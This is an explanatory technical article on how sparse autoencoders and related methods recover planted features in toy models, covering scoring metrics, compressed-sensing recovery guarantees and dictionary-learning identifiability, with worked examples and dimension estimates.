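# What recovering planted features in toy models shows about interpreting large models

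## Planted features and how their recovery is scored

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain the outputs of trained neural networks from the computations inside them. Many of its methods break a network's internal state into simpler parts, called features, that a person can describe in words. Nobody has a list of the true features of a large language model, so researchers cannot check whether a method has found them. They therefore also test these methods on synthetic data. They choose some features, mix them into artificial internal states, give the method only the mixtures, and check whether it returns the original features. Features chosen this way are called planted features, and a method that returns them has recovered them.

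The best-known method of this family is the sparse autoencoder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) say in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark built from planted features, that nearly all work on new sparse autoencoder designs includes some experiment on synthetic data. What we can infer about a language model from success in such an experiment depends on how we define a feature and how we score its recovery.

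### Activations, features and superposition

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, one per neuron, and passes the list on. The list a layer computes for a given input is its activation, a vector x with d entries. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a small language model whose layer had 512 neurons, so each piece of text produced an activation of 512 numbers.

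A feature is a property of the input that the network is supposed to represent, such as "this text is in French", though the word has no agreed definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three working definitions without committing to any. They do adopt the linear representation hypothesis, under which each feature has its own direction, a fixed vector that the network adds to the activation when the feature is present. The network scales this vector by the feature's value, which is how strongly the feature is present.

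Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so one cannot simply read off one feature per neuron. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Elhage and colleagues favour superposition as the explanation, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, so with more than d features, some directions must overlap. When one feature is present, the features that overlap with it look slightly present too, and this false signal is called interference. Interference does little harm as long as the features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present on any one input. Small networks trained on artificial sparse features do represent them in superposition.

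Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features with perpendicular directions. If both directions are rotated 45 degrees away from the neurons' axes, each neuron responds to both features, although the features do not overlap. With or without superposition, one has to find the features' directions, because looking at neurons one by one is not enough.

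### The planted model

Almost all planted-feature experiments use one equation:

x = Az

The matrix A has d rows and m columns. Its column aᵢ is the direction of feature i, usually with length one. The vector z holds the m feature values, at most k of which are nonzero. Superposition means that m is larger than d. The researcher writes a generator that fixes A and then decides which features are present in each artificial activation, and how strongly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and, in the simpler of their two settings, made each feature present with probability 0.00625. Each activation therefore has about 20 features on average, with no strict upper limit k. The method under test receives the activations x, but not A or z.

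Three features in two dimensions are enough to show the difficulty. Shi and colleagues place the three directions at 120 degrees to one another:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−½, √3/2), a₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Each neuron responds to more than one feature. The first neuron, which is the first coordinate, rises with feature 1 and falls with features 2 and 3. The second neuron rises with feature 2, falls with feature 3 and is unaffected by feature 1.

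If the directions are known, the obvious way to find the values is to take the inner product of x with each direction. If only feature 1 is present, with value 1, the three inner products are 1, −½ and −½. The two negative numbers are interference. If feature values cannot be negative, setting these numbers to zero gives exactly the right values in this example.

The simple rule goes wrong when two features are present. If feature 1 has value 1 and feature 2 has value 0.4, the readings are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, so the rule underestimates feature 1 and misses feature 2. A procedure that selects the fewest features that yield x would still find 1 and 0.4, because any other set of non-negative values that yields the same x has all three features present. When all three features are present with equal values, their directions cancel and x is the zero vector, so no procedure can distinguish this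 input from one with no features.

### The sparse autoencoder

In practice, the directions are also unknown. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary, a set of directions whose sparse combinations reconstruct the activations. Its units are called latents to distinguish them from the features, which they may not match. The autoencoder processes an activation in four steps.

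1. The encoder subtracts a constant vector c and applies a matrix E and a bias b: p = E(x − c) + b. This gives one number per latent.
2. A threshold rule σ sets most of these numbers to zero: u = σ(p). A latent whose number survives fires, with value uⱼ.
3. The decoder adds up the directions of the latents that fired: x̂ = Wu + c. The columns wⱼ of W are the learned dictionary, and each is a candidate for some true direction aᵢ.
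4. The loss compares the result with the original and charges for activity: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(u₁ + u₂ + …). Training adjusts E, b, W and c to lower the average loss over many activations.

This loss has no term for the true features. The hope is that a dictionary must contain them to reconstruct the activations from few latents. The encoder is just one matrix and a threshold, which is less powerful than the procedures classical methods use for the same problem. Bricken and colleagues chose this weak encoder partly because a stronger one might find features that the language model itself cannot read.

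The variants in common use differ mostly in how they enforce sparsity:

- **ReLU**, the original, sets negative numbers to zero and relies on the penalty λ, known as an L1 penalty.
- **TopK** keeps the k largest numbers for each activation and needs no penalty.
- **BatchTopK** keeps the largest numbers across a whole batch of activations, which fixes only the average count.
- **JumpReLU** learns a separate threshold for each latent and passes larger numbers through unchanged.
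- **Matryoshka** makes the early part of the dictionary rebuild the activation without help from the rest, at several nested sizes, which pushes general features into the early latents.
- **Matching pursuit** has no encoder matrix. It picks the latent that fits the activation best, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats with the remainder.

### Four scores

Planted features let researchers compare the learned dictionary with the true one. Three of the scores below make this comparison in different ways. The last does not use the true features, so researchers can also compute it on a language model.

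**Nearest cosine.** The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. A feature with true direction aᵢ counts as recovered if its largest cosine with any learned direction wⱼ, maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, wⱼ), exceeds a cutoff. Korznikov and colleagues use 0.8. Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), an early test of sparse autoencoders on planted features, used the average of these maxima instead.

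**Mean correlation coefficient (MCC).** Here each latent may count for one feature only. Among all one-to-one pairings of features with latents, one takes the pairing with the highest total similarity and reports the average:

MCC = (1/n) · max over pairings of Σ |cos(aᵢ, wⱼ)|

where n is the number of features or the number of latents, whichever is smaller. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, take this definition from independent component analysis, an older technique for separating mixed signals. The absolute value means that a reversed direction counts as a perfect match.

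**F1 of firing** measures how closely a latent's firings coincide with the presence of its matched feature, regardless of the angle between them. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present. Recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. F1 is 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall), and the final score is its average over the latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each latent to the feature with the largest absolute cosine similarity.

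**Explained variance.** This is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces:

1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation.

The triangle of three features shows how much these can differ. Here, exactly one feature is present at a time, always with value 1, and each is present a third of the time. The table compares four autoencoders with three latents each. All four can be built with an ordinary ReLU encoder.

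| Autoencoder | Latents firing when feature 1 is present | Nearest cosine above 0.8 | MCC | F1 | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | latent 1 at 1 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shrunken | latent 1 at ½ | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Always on | latent 1 at 7/6, latents 2 and 3 at 1/6 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reversed | latents 2 and 3 at 1 | 0 of 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first three have the correct dictionary. In the always-on version, every latent fires on every input, but the reconstruction is still perfect because the three directions sum to zero and the surplus cancels. In the reversed version, every learned direction is the negative of a true one. Since a₁ = −a₂ − a₃, latents 2 and 3 together reconstruct feature 1 without error. MCC is still perfect, even though latent 1 points opposite to feature 1 and fires only when feature 1 is absent. F1 is zero under the cosine matching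 rule, but it would be 0.67 if latents were paired with features by how often they occur together.

Explained variance does not distinguish the exact autoencoder from the always-on and reversed ones, but the penalty in the loss does, because their latent values add up to 1, 1.5 and 2. The penalty also shrinks latent values. With the correct dictionary, a latent that fires at value v contributes (1 − v)² + λv to the loss, which is smallest at v = 1 − λ/2. At λ = 1 this gives ½, the value in the shrunken row. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured this shrinkage by refitting the values of the latents that had fired, with the penalty removed. Refitting raised the values by 22.5% on average in an autoencoder trained with the L1 penalty and hardly changed them in a TopK autoencoder.

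The other disagreements in the table also occur in larger experiments. Bal trained autoencoders on a toy network that represents 22 features in 8 dimensions and whose feature directions can be read from its weights. Some pairs of features had opposite directions, and the better autoencoder gave two of these pairs one latent each. In one pair, the shared latent fired on every test input that contained the first feature and on none of the 500 that contained the second, although its absolute cosine with the second feature was 0.9997. A count based on absolute cosine would list both features as recovered.

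Good reconstruction with poor recovery is the more common failure. When Bal let 13 latents fire at a time instead of 4, the reconstruction error was about 34 times lower, but the share of features recovered at a cutoff of 0.9 fell from 100% to 11%. In the setting of Korznikov and colleagues described above, a BatchTopK autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of 3,200 features. Matching pursuit had the highest explained variance of the designs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested, but its MCC and F1 were poor. Choosing between autoencoders by reconstruction alone may well mean choosing the worse dictionary.

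The two kinds of recovery score can also favour different settings. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that MCC stays high as more latents fire, while F1 falls on most designs once the number firing passes an optimum.

A recovery percentage means little without its scoring rule. Nearest cosine lets one latent count as the match for several features. MCC prevents this but averages only over the pairs it can form, so with the 4,096 latents and 16,384 planted features of *SynthSAEBench*, it leaves out three quarters of the features. If the true directions lie close together, one learned direction can resemble several of them, so *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) compares methods only within the same level of overlap. In two dimensions, a high cosine is easy to reach. Three evenly spaced directions in a plane always include one within 60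 degrees of any target, so even a useless dictionary with that layout has a nearest cosine of at least 0.5.

### Three meanings of "recovers features"

A claim that a method recovers features may rest on one experiment. Song and colleagues planted 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 present at a time. A TopK autoencoder reached an MCC of 0.97, against 0.63 for one with the L1 penalty. They had set the dictionary size and, for TopK, the number of active latents to the true values, which requires knowing the generator. The result has been shown only for this generator and these settings.

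It can also be a theorem, which covers all data that meet its assumptions. The triangle example gives a simple one. Suppose every activation holds exactly one feature, and the autoencoder must rebuild each activation exactly from one latent. The activations then lie along three rays from the origin, so a dictionary of three directions must have one along each ray. This is true however strong or frequent the features are, as long as each occurs. If the autoencoder can use two latents per activation, this conclusion no longer holds, because the reversed dictionary fits equally well.

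Song and colleagues adapt a general result of this type. If no two different vectors with at most k nonzero values produce the same activation, then a suitable set of k·C(m,k)² activations determines the dictionary up to the order and scale of its columns, where C(m,k) is the number of ways to choose k features from m. For 16 features with 3 present, that is 940,800 activations. Their experiment succeeded with 50,000, so the theorem's count does not explain the success. Uniqueness also does not guarantee that training will find the unique answer. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues from a theorem with different assumptions that sparse autoencoders generally fail to recover all features unless the features are extremely sparse.

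Most readers, though, will take the statement to mean that the latents correspond to features a language model uses. Here there is no A or z to compare with. The model may not be built from such features at all, and Bricken and colleagues leave open whether features are real components of a model or a convenient description after the fact. Even a correctly identified direction may play no part in what the model does next, so Shi and colleagues count finding a direction and showing its effect on behaviour as separate grades of evidence. Without a known A and z, researchers use proxy metrics, such as how well a few latents predict a named property of the text.

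Failure on planted data is easier to interpret than success. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test because a method that fails on activations constructed as sparse sums of fixed directions is unlikely to work on a real model. A good score on one generator supports a claim about a language model only if there is reason to expect the same result on other kinds of data, and evidence that the model's activations are one of those kinds.

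## Reading feature values when the directions are known

Recovering planted features requires finding the feature directions and working out which features are present in each activation and how strongly. The second task is easier to analyze on its own. When the true matrix A of feature directions is known and only the values z in x = Az are missing, compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, has exact theorems about when z can be recovered. These theorems also limit what a sparse autoencoder can do, because it has to read the values as well as learn the directions.

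### When only one answer fits

With more features than dimensions, the equation x = Az has infinitely many solutions. Sparsity can narrow them down to one. Suppose two different vectors z and z′, each with at most k nonzero values, give the same activation. Then

A(z − z′) = 0

and the difference z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. So if A maps no nonzero vector with at most 2k nonzero entries to zero, each activation has only one k-sparse explanation. The converse also holds. If A does map such a vector to zero, one can leave half of its nonzero entries in z and move the other half, with their signs flipped, into z′. The two halves then give the same activation.

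The usual way to state this condition uses the spark of A, which is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. Every k-sparse vector has its own activation exactly when

spark(A) > 2k.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, trace the condition to work by Donoho and Elad from 2003.

The three directions at 120 degrees have spark 3, because a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 0 while no two of them are dependent. The condition therefore holds for k = 1 and fails for k = 2. For example, the values (1, −1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) give the same activation. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) illustrate such collisions with colours in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, where the three directions stand for red, green and blue. A dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with values (1, 2/3, 2/3) both land on the point (1/3, 0), because they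 differ by 2/3 of each colour, and equal amounts of the three colours cancel.

The salmon uses all three colours. Non-negative values with at most two colours present never collide, as the earlier triangle example showed. The spark condition allows for negative values, so it can be stricter than necessary for features that are never negative.

Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1. Random directions reach this maximum with probability one, so 2k dimensions are enough to make k-sparse values unique. The benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso has 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, with 34 features active on average. If its directions were fully random, no two different sets of feature values with at most 384 active features each would produce the same activation.

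Uniqueness alone is of little practical use, however. A direct search for the right 34 features would have to check more than 10¹⁰⁴ possible sets. The condition also excludes only exact collisions, so two very different sets of features could still give almost the same activation, and a little noise would make them indistinguishable.

### Guarantees from pairwise overlap

Computing the spark is itself intractable for large matrices, but the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between two different directions, is easy to compute and gives a lower bound on it. Suppose s columns of length one add up to zero with weights c₁, …, cₛ, and let cᵢ be the weight with the largest absolute value. Taking the inner product of the sum with aᵢ gives

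cᵢ = −Σ cⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩, summed over the other s − 1 columns.

Each term on the right is at most μ|cᵢ| in size. Hence 1 ≤ (s − 1)μ, so any dependent set has at least 1 + 1/μ columns. Combined with the spark condition, this gives the coherence guarantee: k-sparse values are unique whenever

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

Fast algorithms also find the values under this condition. *Greed is Good* (Tropp, 2004) gives a single sufficient condition for both orthogonal matching pursuit and basis pursuit to succeed, and low coherence is enough to meet it. Orthogonal matching pursuit is a version of matching pursuit that refits all the values chosen so far after each pick. Basis pursuit is described below.

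The guarantee covers few features, because coherence cannot be very low when there are many more directions than dimensions. The Welch bound gives the limit:

μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

The bound follows from the entries of AᵀA, the matrix of inner products between all pairs of directions. Its m diagonal entries are 1 and its rank is at most d, so its squared entries sum to at least m²/d. The diagonal contributes m to this sum, so the other m(m − 1) squared entries sum to at least m²/d − m. The largest of these is at least their average. The triangle of directions reaches the bound exactly, with coherence ½.

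For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, the lower bound on coherence is about 0.035. Directions that achieved this bound would give (1 + 1/0.035)/2 ≈ 14.7, so the coherence guarantee covers at most 14 active features. To cover 34, the layer would need at least 3,500 dimensions. The benchmark's directions overlap more than the bound requires. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso took each direction's largest absolute cosine with any other direction and found an average of about 0.15. The coherence is the largest of these cosines, so it is at least about 0.15, and the guarantee covers at most 3 active features.

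When m is much larger than d, the Welch bound is close to 1/√d, so the number of active features for which coherence can guarantee recovery grows only as √d. Shi and colleagues point out that this limit comes from the proof technique, and that stronger properties of A can guarantee recovery of more features.

### The restricted isometry property and basis pursuit

The best-known of these properties is the restricted isometry property, or RIP. A matrix satisfies it at sparsity s with constant δ if

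(1 − δ)‖h‖² ≤ ‖Ah‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖h‖²

for every vector h with at most s nonzero entries. Setting s = 2k and h = z − z′ shows why this is useful. If δ is below 1, two k-sparse vectors that are far apart always have activations that are far apart too. This excludes near-collisions as well as exact ones.

To compare RIP with coherence, one can expand the squared length:

‖Ah‖² = ‖h‖² + Σ hᵢhⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩, summed over all i ≠ j.

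If all we know is that no overlap exceeds μ, the sum could be as large as (s − 1)μ‖h‖². With s = 2k, this is smaller than ‖h‖² exactly when k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, which is the coherence guarantee again. This guarantee assumes that every overlap is as large as the largest one and that all their contributions to the sum have the same sign. Overlaps between random directions vary in size and sign, so they largely cancel. Proofs that account for this cancellation show that a random matrix very probably satisfies RIP once d reaches some constant times k log(m/k). The number of active features can then grow almost in proportion to the dimension.

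RIP also removes the need to search through sets of features. Basis pursuit chooses the solution of Az′ = x with the smallest sum of absolute values |z′₁| + … + |z′ₘ|. A computer can solve this efficiently as a linear program, whereas minimizing the number of nonzero values is a combinatorial problem. *Robust Uncertainty Principles* (Candès, Romberg and Tao, 2006) used the same kind of minimization to reconstruct signals exactly from a small part of their frequency information. For some matrices with d of order k log(m/k), basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse vector exactly. With noise, the error stays in proportion to the noise if the RIP constant at sparsity 2k is below √2 − 1 (about 0.41). *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) reviews this result.

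The advantage over coherence lies in how the guarantee scales, and there may be no advantage at moderate sizes. For two sets of 34 features, the constant has to hold for every set of 68 directions. By a standard estimate for random matrices, even a typical set of 68 random directions in 768 dimensions stretches the squared length of some combination by about two thirds, well above 0.41. So this theorem does not cover the benchmark's 34 active features either.

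In practice, such methods do better than their guarantees. Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave the true directions of planted features to FISTA, an iterative algorithm for a noise-tolerant version of basis pursuit. It recovered the values almost perfectly at every scale they tested, including for combinations of features that they had excluded when training the autoencoders they compared it with.

### The Donoho–Tanner threshold

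In *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*, Donoho and Tanner (2005) used geometry to find the point at which basis pursuit typically stops working. The vectors z whose absolute values add up to at most 1 form a polytope with 2m corners, one for each feature at +1 and one for each at −1. Multiplying by A flattens this polytope into d dimensions. Each choice of k features with given signs corresponds to one face of the original polytope. Basis pursuit recovers the vectors on that face if the face stays on the outside of the flattened polytope, and fails if it ends up in the interior.

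With the triangle of directions, the polytope is an octahedron and its flattened image is a regular hexagon with corners at ±a₁, ±a₂ and ±a₃. All six of the octahedron's corners stay on the outside, so basis pursuit recovers any single feature. Six of its twelve edges join features of opposite sign and become sides of the hexagon. The other six end up inside, and basis pursuit does not recover the same-sign pairs they join. For example, if features 1 and 2 both have value 1, the activation is −a₃, and basis pursuit returns feature 3 at −1 because this has a smaller sum of absolute values. Requiring non-negative values rules out that answer, and basis pursuit then recovers every pair of positive features.

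In high dimensions with random directions, the change from success to failure is sharp. When m is much larger than d, almost all faces stay on the outside if

d > 2k log(m/d)

and a substantial share of them disappear if d is smaller. *Universality in polytope phase transitions and message passing algorithms* (2012) defines success in the same spirit, by the fraction of all possible choices of k features for which the minimization returns the right answer.

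In the benchmark, log(16,384/768) is about 3.06, so recovery typically succeeds with up to about 768/(2 × 3.06) ≈ 125 active features, well above the benchmark's 34. Those 34 are not chosen at random, since some planted features tend to occur together and others are present only when a parent feature is. But the directions started as random vectors chosen without regard to which features occur together, so these sets should be no harder to read than others. Someone who knew the directions could therefore recover nearly all of the benchmark's feature values exactly, although the coherence guarantee covers only 3 active features.

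Success on every set of k features is a stricter requirement. Donoho and Tanner show that a random matrix very probably meets it when d > 2e·k log(m/(d√π)). For the benchmark, this formula gives a limit of 56 active features, but it overestimates the limit at such moderate ratios of m to d, so it does not establish whether every set of 34 can be recovered. With twice as many directions as dimensions, basis pursuit recovers typical vectors with up to 38% as many active features as dimensions, but Donoho and Tanner could guarantee recovery of all vectors only up to 9%. For non-negative values, the figures are 56% and 13%. The threshold for typical vectors is an exact boundary, but *Living on the edge* (2013) lists as an open question whether recovery of all vectors has a sharp threshold.

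### Reading with one fixed linear map

Basis pursuit solves a new optimization problem for each activation. A neuron in the next layer of a network cannot do this in one step, because it computes a weighted sum of the activation and then applies a simple function. A ReLU autoencoder's encoder and a linear probe, which is a classifier that researchers train to detect one property from activations, have the same form.

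Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, therefore distinguish two claims that researchers often run together. Linear representation is the planted model's equation, x = Az. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a fixed probe vector bᵢ whose inner product with the activation is close to the feature's value. They require

|⟨bᵢ, Az⟩ − zᵢ| < ε

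for every feature i and every k-sparse z with values between −1 and 1. Writing out the inner product shows what could go wrong:

⟨bᵢ, Az⟩ = zᵢ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ + Σ zⱼ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩, summed over the other active features.

The sum is the interference, and it has to stay small whichever k features are active.

For a fixed ε, Garg and colleagues prove that on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough, and that at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. If k stays fixed, the number of linearly readable features a layer can hold therefore grows exponentially with its dimension. But the dimension has to grow almost as fast as the square of the number of simultaneously active features, while with basis pursuit it would grow roughly in proportion to that number.

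To get the sufficient bound, we use each feature's direction as its probe and require all pairwise cosines between directions to be below ε/k in absolute value. At most k features contribute interference, so the total is below ε. Random directions in d dimensions have cosines this small once d is of order (k²/ε²) log m.

The necessary bound is harder, because it must rule out every possible choice of directions and probes. Suppose that d is too small.

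1. Arrange the numbers ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ in an m × m matrix. Its diagonal entries are close to 1, and its rank is at most d.
2. By a theorem of Noga Alon, a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. Applied to parts of this matrix, it implies that any group of about m/(4k) features includes a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
3. Draw a graph that links every interfering pair. Since any group of that size contains a link, Turán's theorem implies that the graph has many links. Some probe must then pick up interference above ε/k from at least 2k other features.
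4. At least k of these push the reading in the same direction. If exactly those k features are active, the probe reads more than ε in size for a feature that is absent, which breaks the requirement.

Step 1 involves overlaps between probes and directions, which can differ greatly from the overlaps among the directions themselves. Garg and colleagues start with nearly perpendicular vectors of length one, then add one long vector to every feature direction and a different long vector to every probe. If the added vectors have length 3, any two feature directions have a cosine of about 0.9, so the coherence guarantee covers only one active feature. The probes still read k features accurately, with a number of dimensions that differs only by a constant factor, because the two added vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to everything else. High coherence therefore does not prove that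 features are hard to read. However, the construction relies on unusually long vectors. If all directions and probes have length one and the error is close to zero, each probe has to point almost exactly along its feature.

Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and an activation function does not remove the quadratic growth when features are either 0 or 1 and the reader only has to tell whether each is present. An increasing function preserves order, so if its output separates the two cases, a threshold on the plain inner product separates them too. The result covers functions that act on each number separately, such as ReLU and JumpReLU. It does not apply directly to TopK, which compares the numbers with one another.

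A ReLU can still help. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features in one dimension with opposite directions, a₁ = 1 and a₂ = −1, each present independently with probability p and value 1. The best linear reading explains only half of the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. Applying a ReLU to x and to −x gives both values correctly unless both features are present, and explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, or 99% when p is 0.01. The ReLU improves average accuracy by removing negative readings, but it does not increase the number of features that can be active together.

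### Why a fixed set of active features is easier

Vompa obtains a bound that grows only in proportion to k, although the reader is again a fixed linear map. The dictionary consists of random directions of length one, each direction also serves as its own probe, and the set of active features is fixed before anyone draws the directions. The inner product of two random directions averages zero and has variance 1/d. The interference from k active features with values between −1 and 1 therefore has variance at most k/d, so its typical size is √(k/d) at most. Vompa proves that the chance of an interference of ε or more on one feature is at most 2 exp(−dε²/(2k)). Adding up this chance over all m features gives a sufficient number of dimensions, without noise:

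d ≥ (2k/ε²) log(2m/p)

where p is the accepted probability that any reading is wrong by ε or more. In simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials per setting, a closely related approximation matched the observed failure rate well when failures were rare.

Vompa's bound guarantees that most random dictionaries work for any given set of active features, while Garg and colleagues require a single dictionary that works for every set. With a million features of which 100 are active, there are about 10⁴⁴² such sets. To cover them all by Vompa's argument, the failure probability for each would have to be below 10⁻⁴⁴², which would add about k log(m/k) to the logarithm in the formula. Because the formula multiplies that logarithm by k, the bound would again grow quadratically in k.

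Some sets of active features cause errors above the permitted limit, but they are extremely rare. In the million-feature example, with ε = 0.5 and p = 1%, Vompa's formula gives about 15,300 dimensions. If someone activated the 100 features with the largest positive overlap with an absent feature, the absent feature would read about 3.2, over six times the permitted error. A set chosen without looking at the dictionary would almost never produce such an error. A trained network might produce one if it gives related features such as "Christmas" and "December" similar directions, because the active features may then not be independent of the directions, as Vompa's proof requires.

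Ivanitskiy and colleagues find the same contrast for a single reader, ReLU(AᵀAz + b), applied to features that are 0 or 1. If the directions are evenly spread and overlap little, it identifies the active features in a random set with high probability when their expected number is up to order d/log m. Their guarantees for all sets only cover up to order √d active features. The square root again comes from the coherence μ. With k active features, the reading is at most kμ for an absent feature and at least 1 − (k − 1)μ for a present one, so a threshold can always separate them when k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

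In the benchmark's 768 dimensions, a single linear reading makes mistakes even on typical inputs. With ε = 0.5 and p = 1%, Vompa's formula would require about 4,100 dimensions. If the directions are random and all 34 active features have value 1, the interference on each reading in 768 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.21. A threshold at 0.5 would wrongly mark about 140 of the 16,350 absent features as present. A threshold at 0.8 would wrongly mark about one, but it would miss about 6 of the 34 that are present. Basis pursuit could recover the same values exactly.

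### A million features with 100 active

Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare nonlinear and linear recovery in the million-feature case. They estimate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions, using k log(m/k), and linear recovery about 20,000, using (k²/log k) log(m/k). By these estimates, a typical layer of 4,096 dimensions has enough for nonlinear recovery but far too few for linear recovery. Both formulas have unknown constants, which the estimates set to one, so the figures show only how the requirements scale.

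Results with known constants give a better estimate of how many dimensions are needed. For basis pursuit on typical inputs, the required dimension d can be found by solving d = 2k log(m/d). For a single threshold on a linear reading, with features that are 0 or 1, the threshold has to lie above the largest interference among m absent features and below the smallest reading among k present ones. With random directions, this requires about 2k(√log m + √log k)² dimensions. When m = k⁴, this is 18k log k, the figure that *The Ball and the Box* (2026) gives for one layer of threshold readouts.

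| Reader | Active sets covered | Formula | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear recovery, constant set to one | All | k log(m/k) | 920 |
| Basis pursuit | Nearly all | d = 2k log(m/d) | 1,300 |
| Linear reading with one threshold, values 0 or 1 | Nearly all | 2k(√log m + √log k)² | 6,900 |
| Linear reading, error below 0.5 | Any one fixed set, with 99% probability | (2k/ε²) log(2m/p) | 15,300 |
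| Linear reading, constant set to one | All | (k²/log k) log(m/k) | 20,000 |

The figure of 920 is too low for basis pursuit with random directions, which fails on many typical inputs below about 1,300 dimensions. The figure of 20,000 is uncertain because the proof by Garg and colleagues requires ε to be above √5·k^(3/2)/√m, which is about 2.2 here. An error bound that large is meaningless for values between −1 and 1, since a reader that always outputs zero is never wrong by more than 1. With an error of 0.5 and 100 active features, their theorem applies only above 20 million features. The explicit constant in their sufficient bound gives more than two million dimensions, when a million would already give each feature its own.

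On typical inputs with random directions, a layer of 4,096 dimensions is still large enough for basis pursuit but too small for a linear reading with a single threshold. The linear reading needs about five times as many dimensions as basis pursuit, rather than the 22 times that the simplified formulas suggest.

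## Finding the directions when they are unknown

In compressed sensing, one knows the matrix A. With a language model one has only the activations, so an interpretability method has to work out both factors of x = Az, the directions and the values. The equation alone does not determine them. As Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out, for any invertible m × m matrix M,

x = Az = (AM)(M⁻¹z).

The columns of AM are different directions from the columns of A, and M⁻¹z is a different list of values from z, but (AM)(M⁻¹z) = Az for every input. Perfect reconstruction is therefore no evidence for A over AM. More data does not help, because the same M works for all activations.

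Sparsity excludes most choices of M. For example, if M⁻¹ replaces the values z₁ and z₂ with z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂, an input that contains only feature 1 has two nonzero values instead of one. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that if M⁻¹z is k-sparse for every k-sparse z, where k is less than m, then M can only reorder and rescale the features. Neither change matters, since the order of features is arbitrary and directions have length one by convention.

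However, a rival dictionary can differ from the true one in ways that the form AM doesn't cover. It can have a different number of directions, and its values can be set separately for each input. For a sparse autoencoder to find the true directions, they should be the only sparse explanation of the data, the training loss should be lowest at those directions, and training should reach them. Most theorems establish only one of these conditions.

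### When the sparse explanation is unique

Hillar and Sommer assume that A satisfies the spark condition, so each activation can be written in only one way as a combination of at most k columns of A. Suppose a second matrix B, also with m columns, can rebuild every activation exactly from at most k of its own columns. They show that, with enough samples, B must equal A up to the order and scale of its columns.

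1. All activations that contain features 1 and 2 lie in the plane through a₁ and a₂. B has only finitely many pairs of columns, so with enough samples in this plane, two that are not parallel must use the same pair. That pair then spans the same plane.
2. This holds for every pair of features. Different pairs of features span different planes, and the two dictionaries have equally many pairs, so the pairs match one to one.
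3. Any column b of B belongs to several pairs, so it lies in at least two of the true planes.
4. By the spark condition, two true planes share a line only if they have a feature in common, and the line is that feature's direction. So b points along a true direction.

The argument depends on features occurring in varied combinations. If features 1 and 2 only ever occur together, the data determine the plane containing their directions but not the directions themselves, because many other pairs of directions in that plane fit the data equally well.

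The number of samples needed depends on how one chooses them. Song and colleagues used the figure k·C(m,k)², which applies to a specially constructed set of values that works for every suitable A. If the values are random, k + 1 samples for each set of k features are enough with probability one. For 16 features with 3 present, that is 4 × 560 = 2,240 samples instead of 940,800. If all 560 combinations are equally common, Song and colleagues' 50,000 activations contain each about 89 times, so the true directions were very probably the only sparse explanation of their data. Their L1 autoencoder therefore probably did poorly because of its loss or its training.

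For larger problems, such as the benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, nobody could collect samples of every combination. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) shows that far fewer samples are enough if features occur at random. Its model assumes that there are as many features as dimensions, that A is invertible, and that each feature is present independently with the same probability and has values symmetric around zero. A constant times m log m samples are then enough to make the answer unique. When features are rare, no method could succeed with a smaller order of samples, because every feature has to appear at least once.

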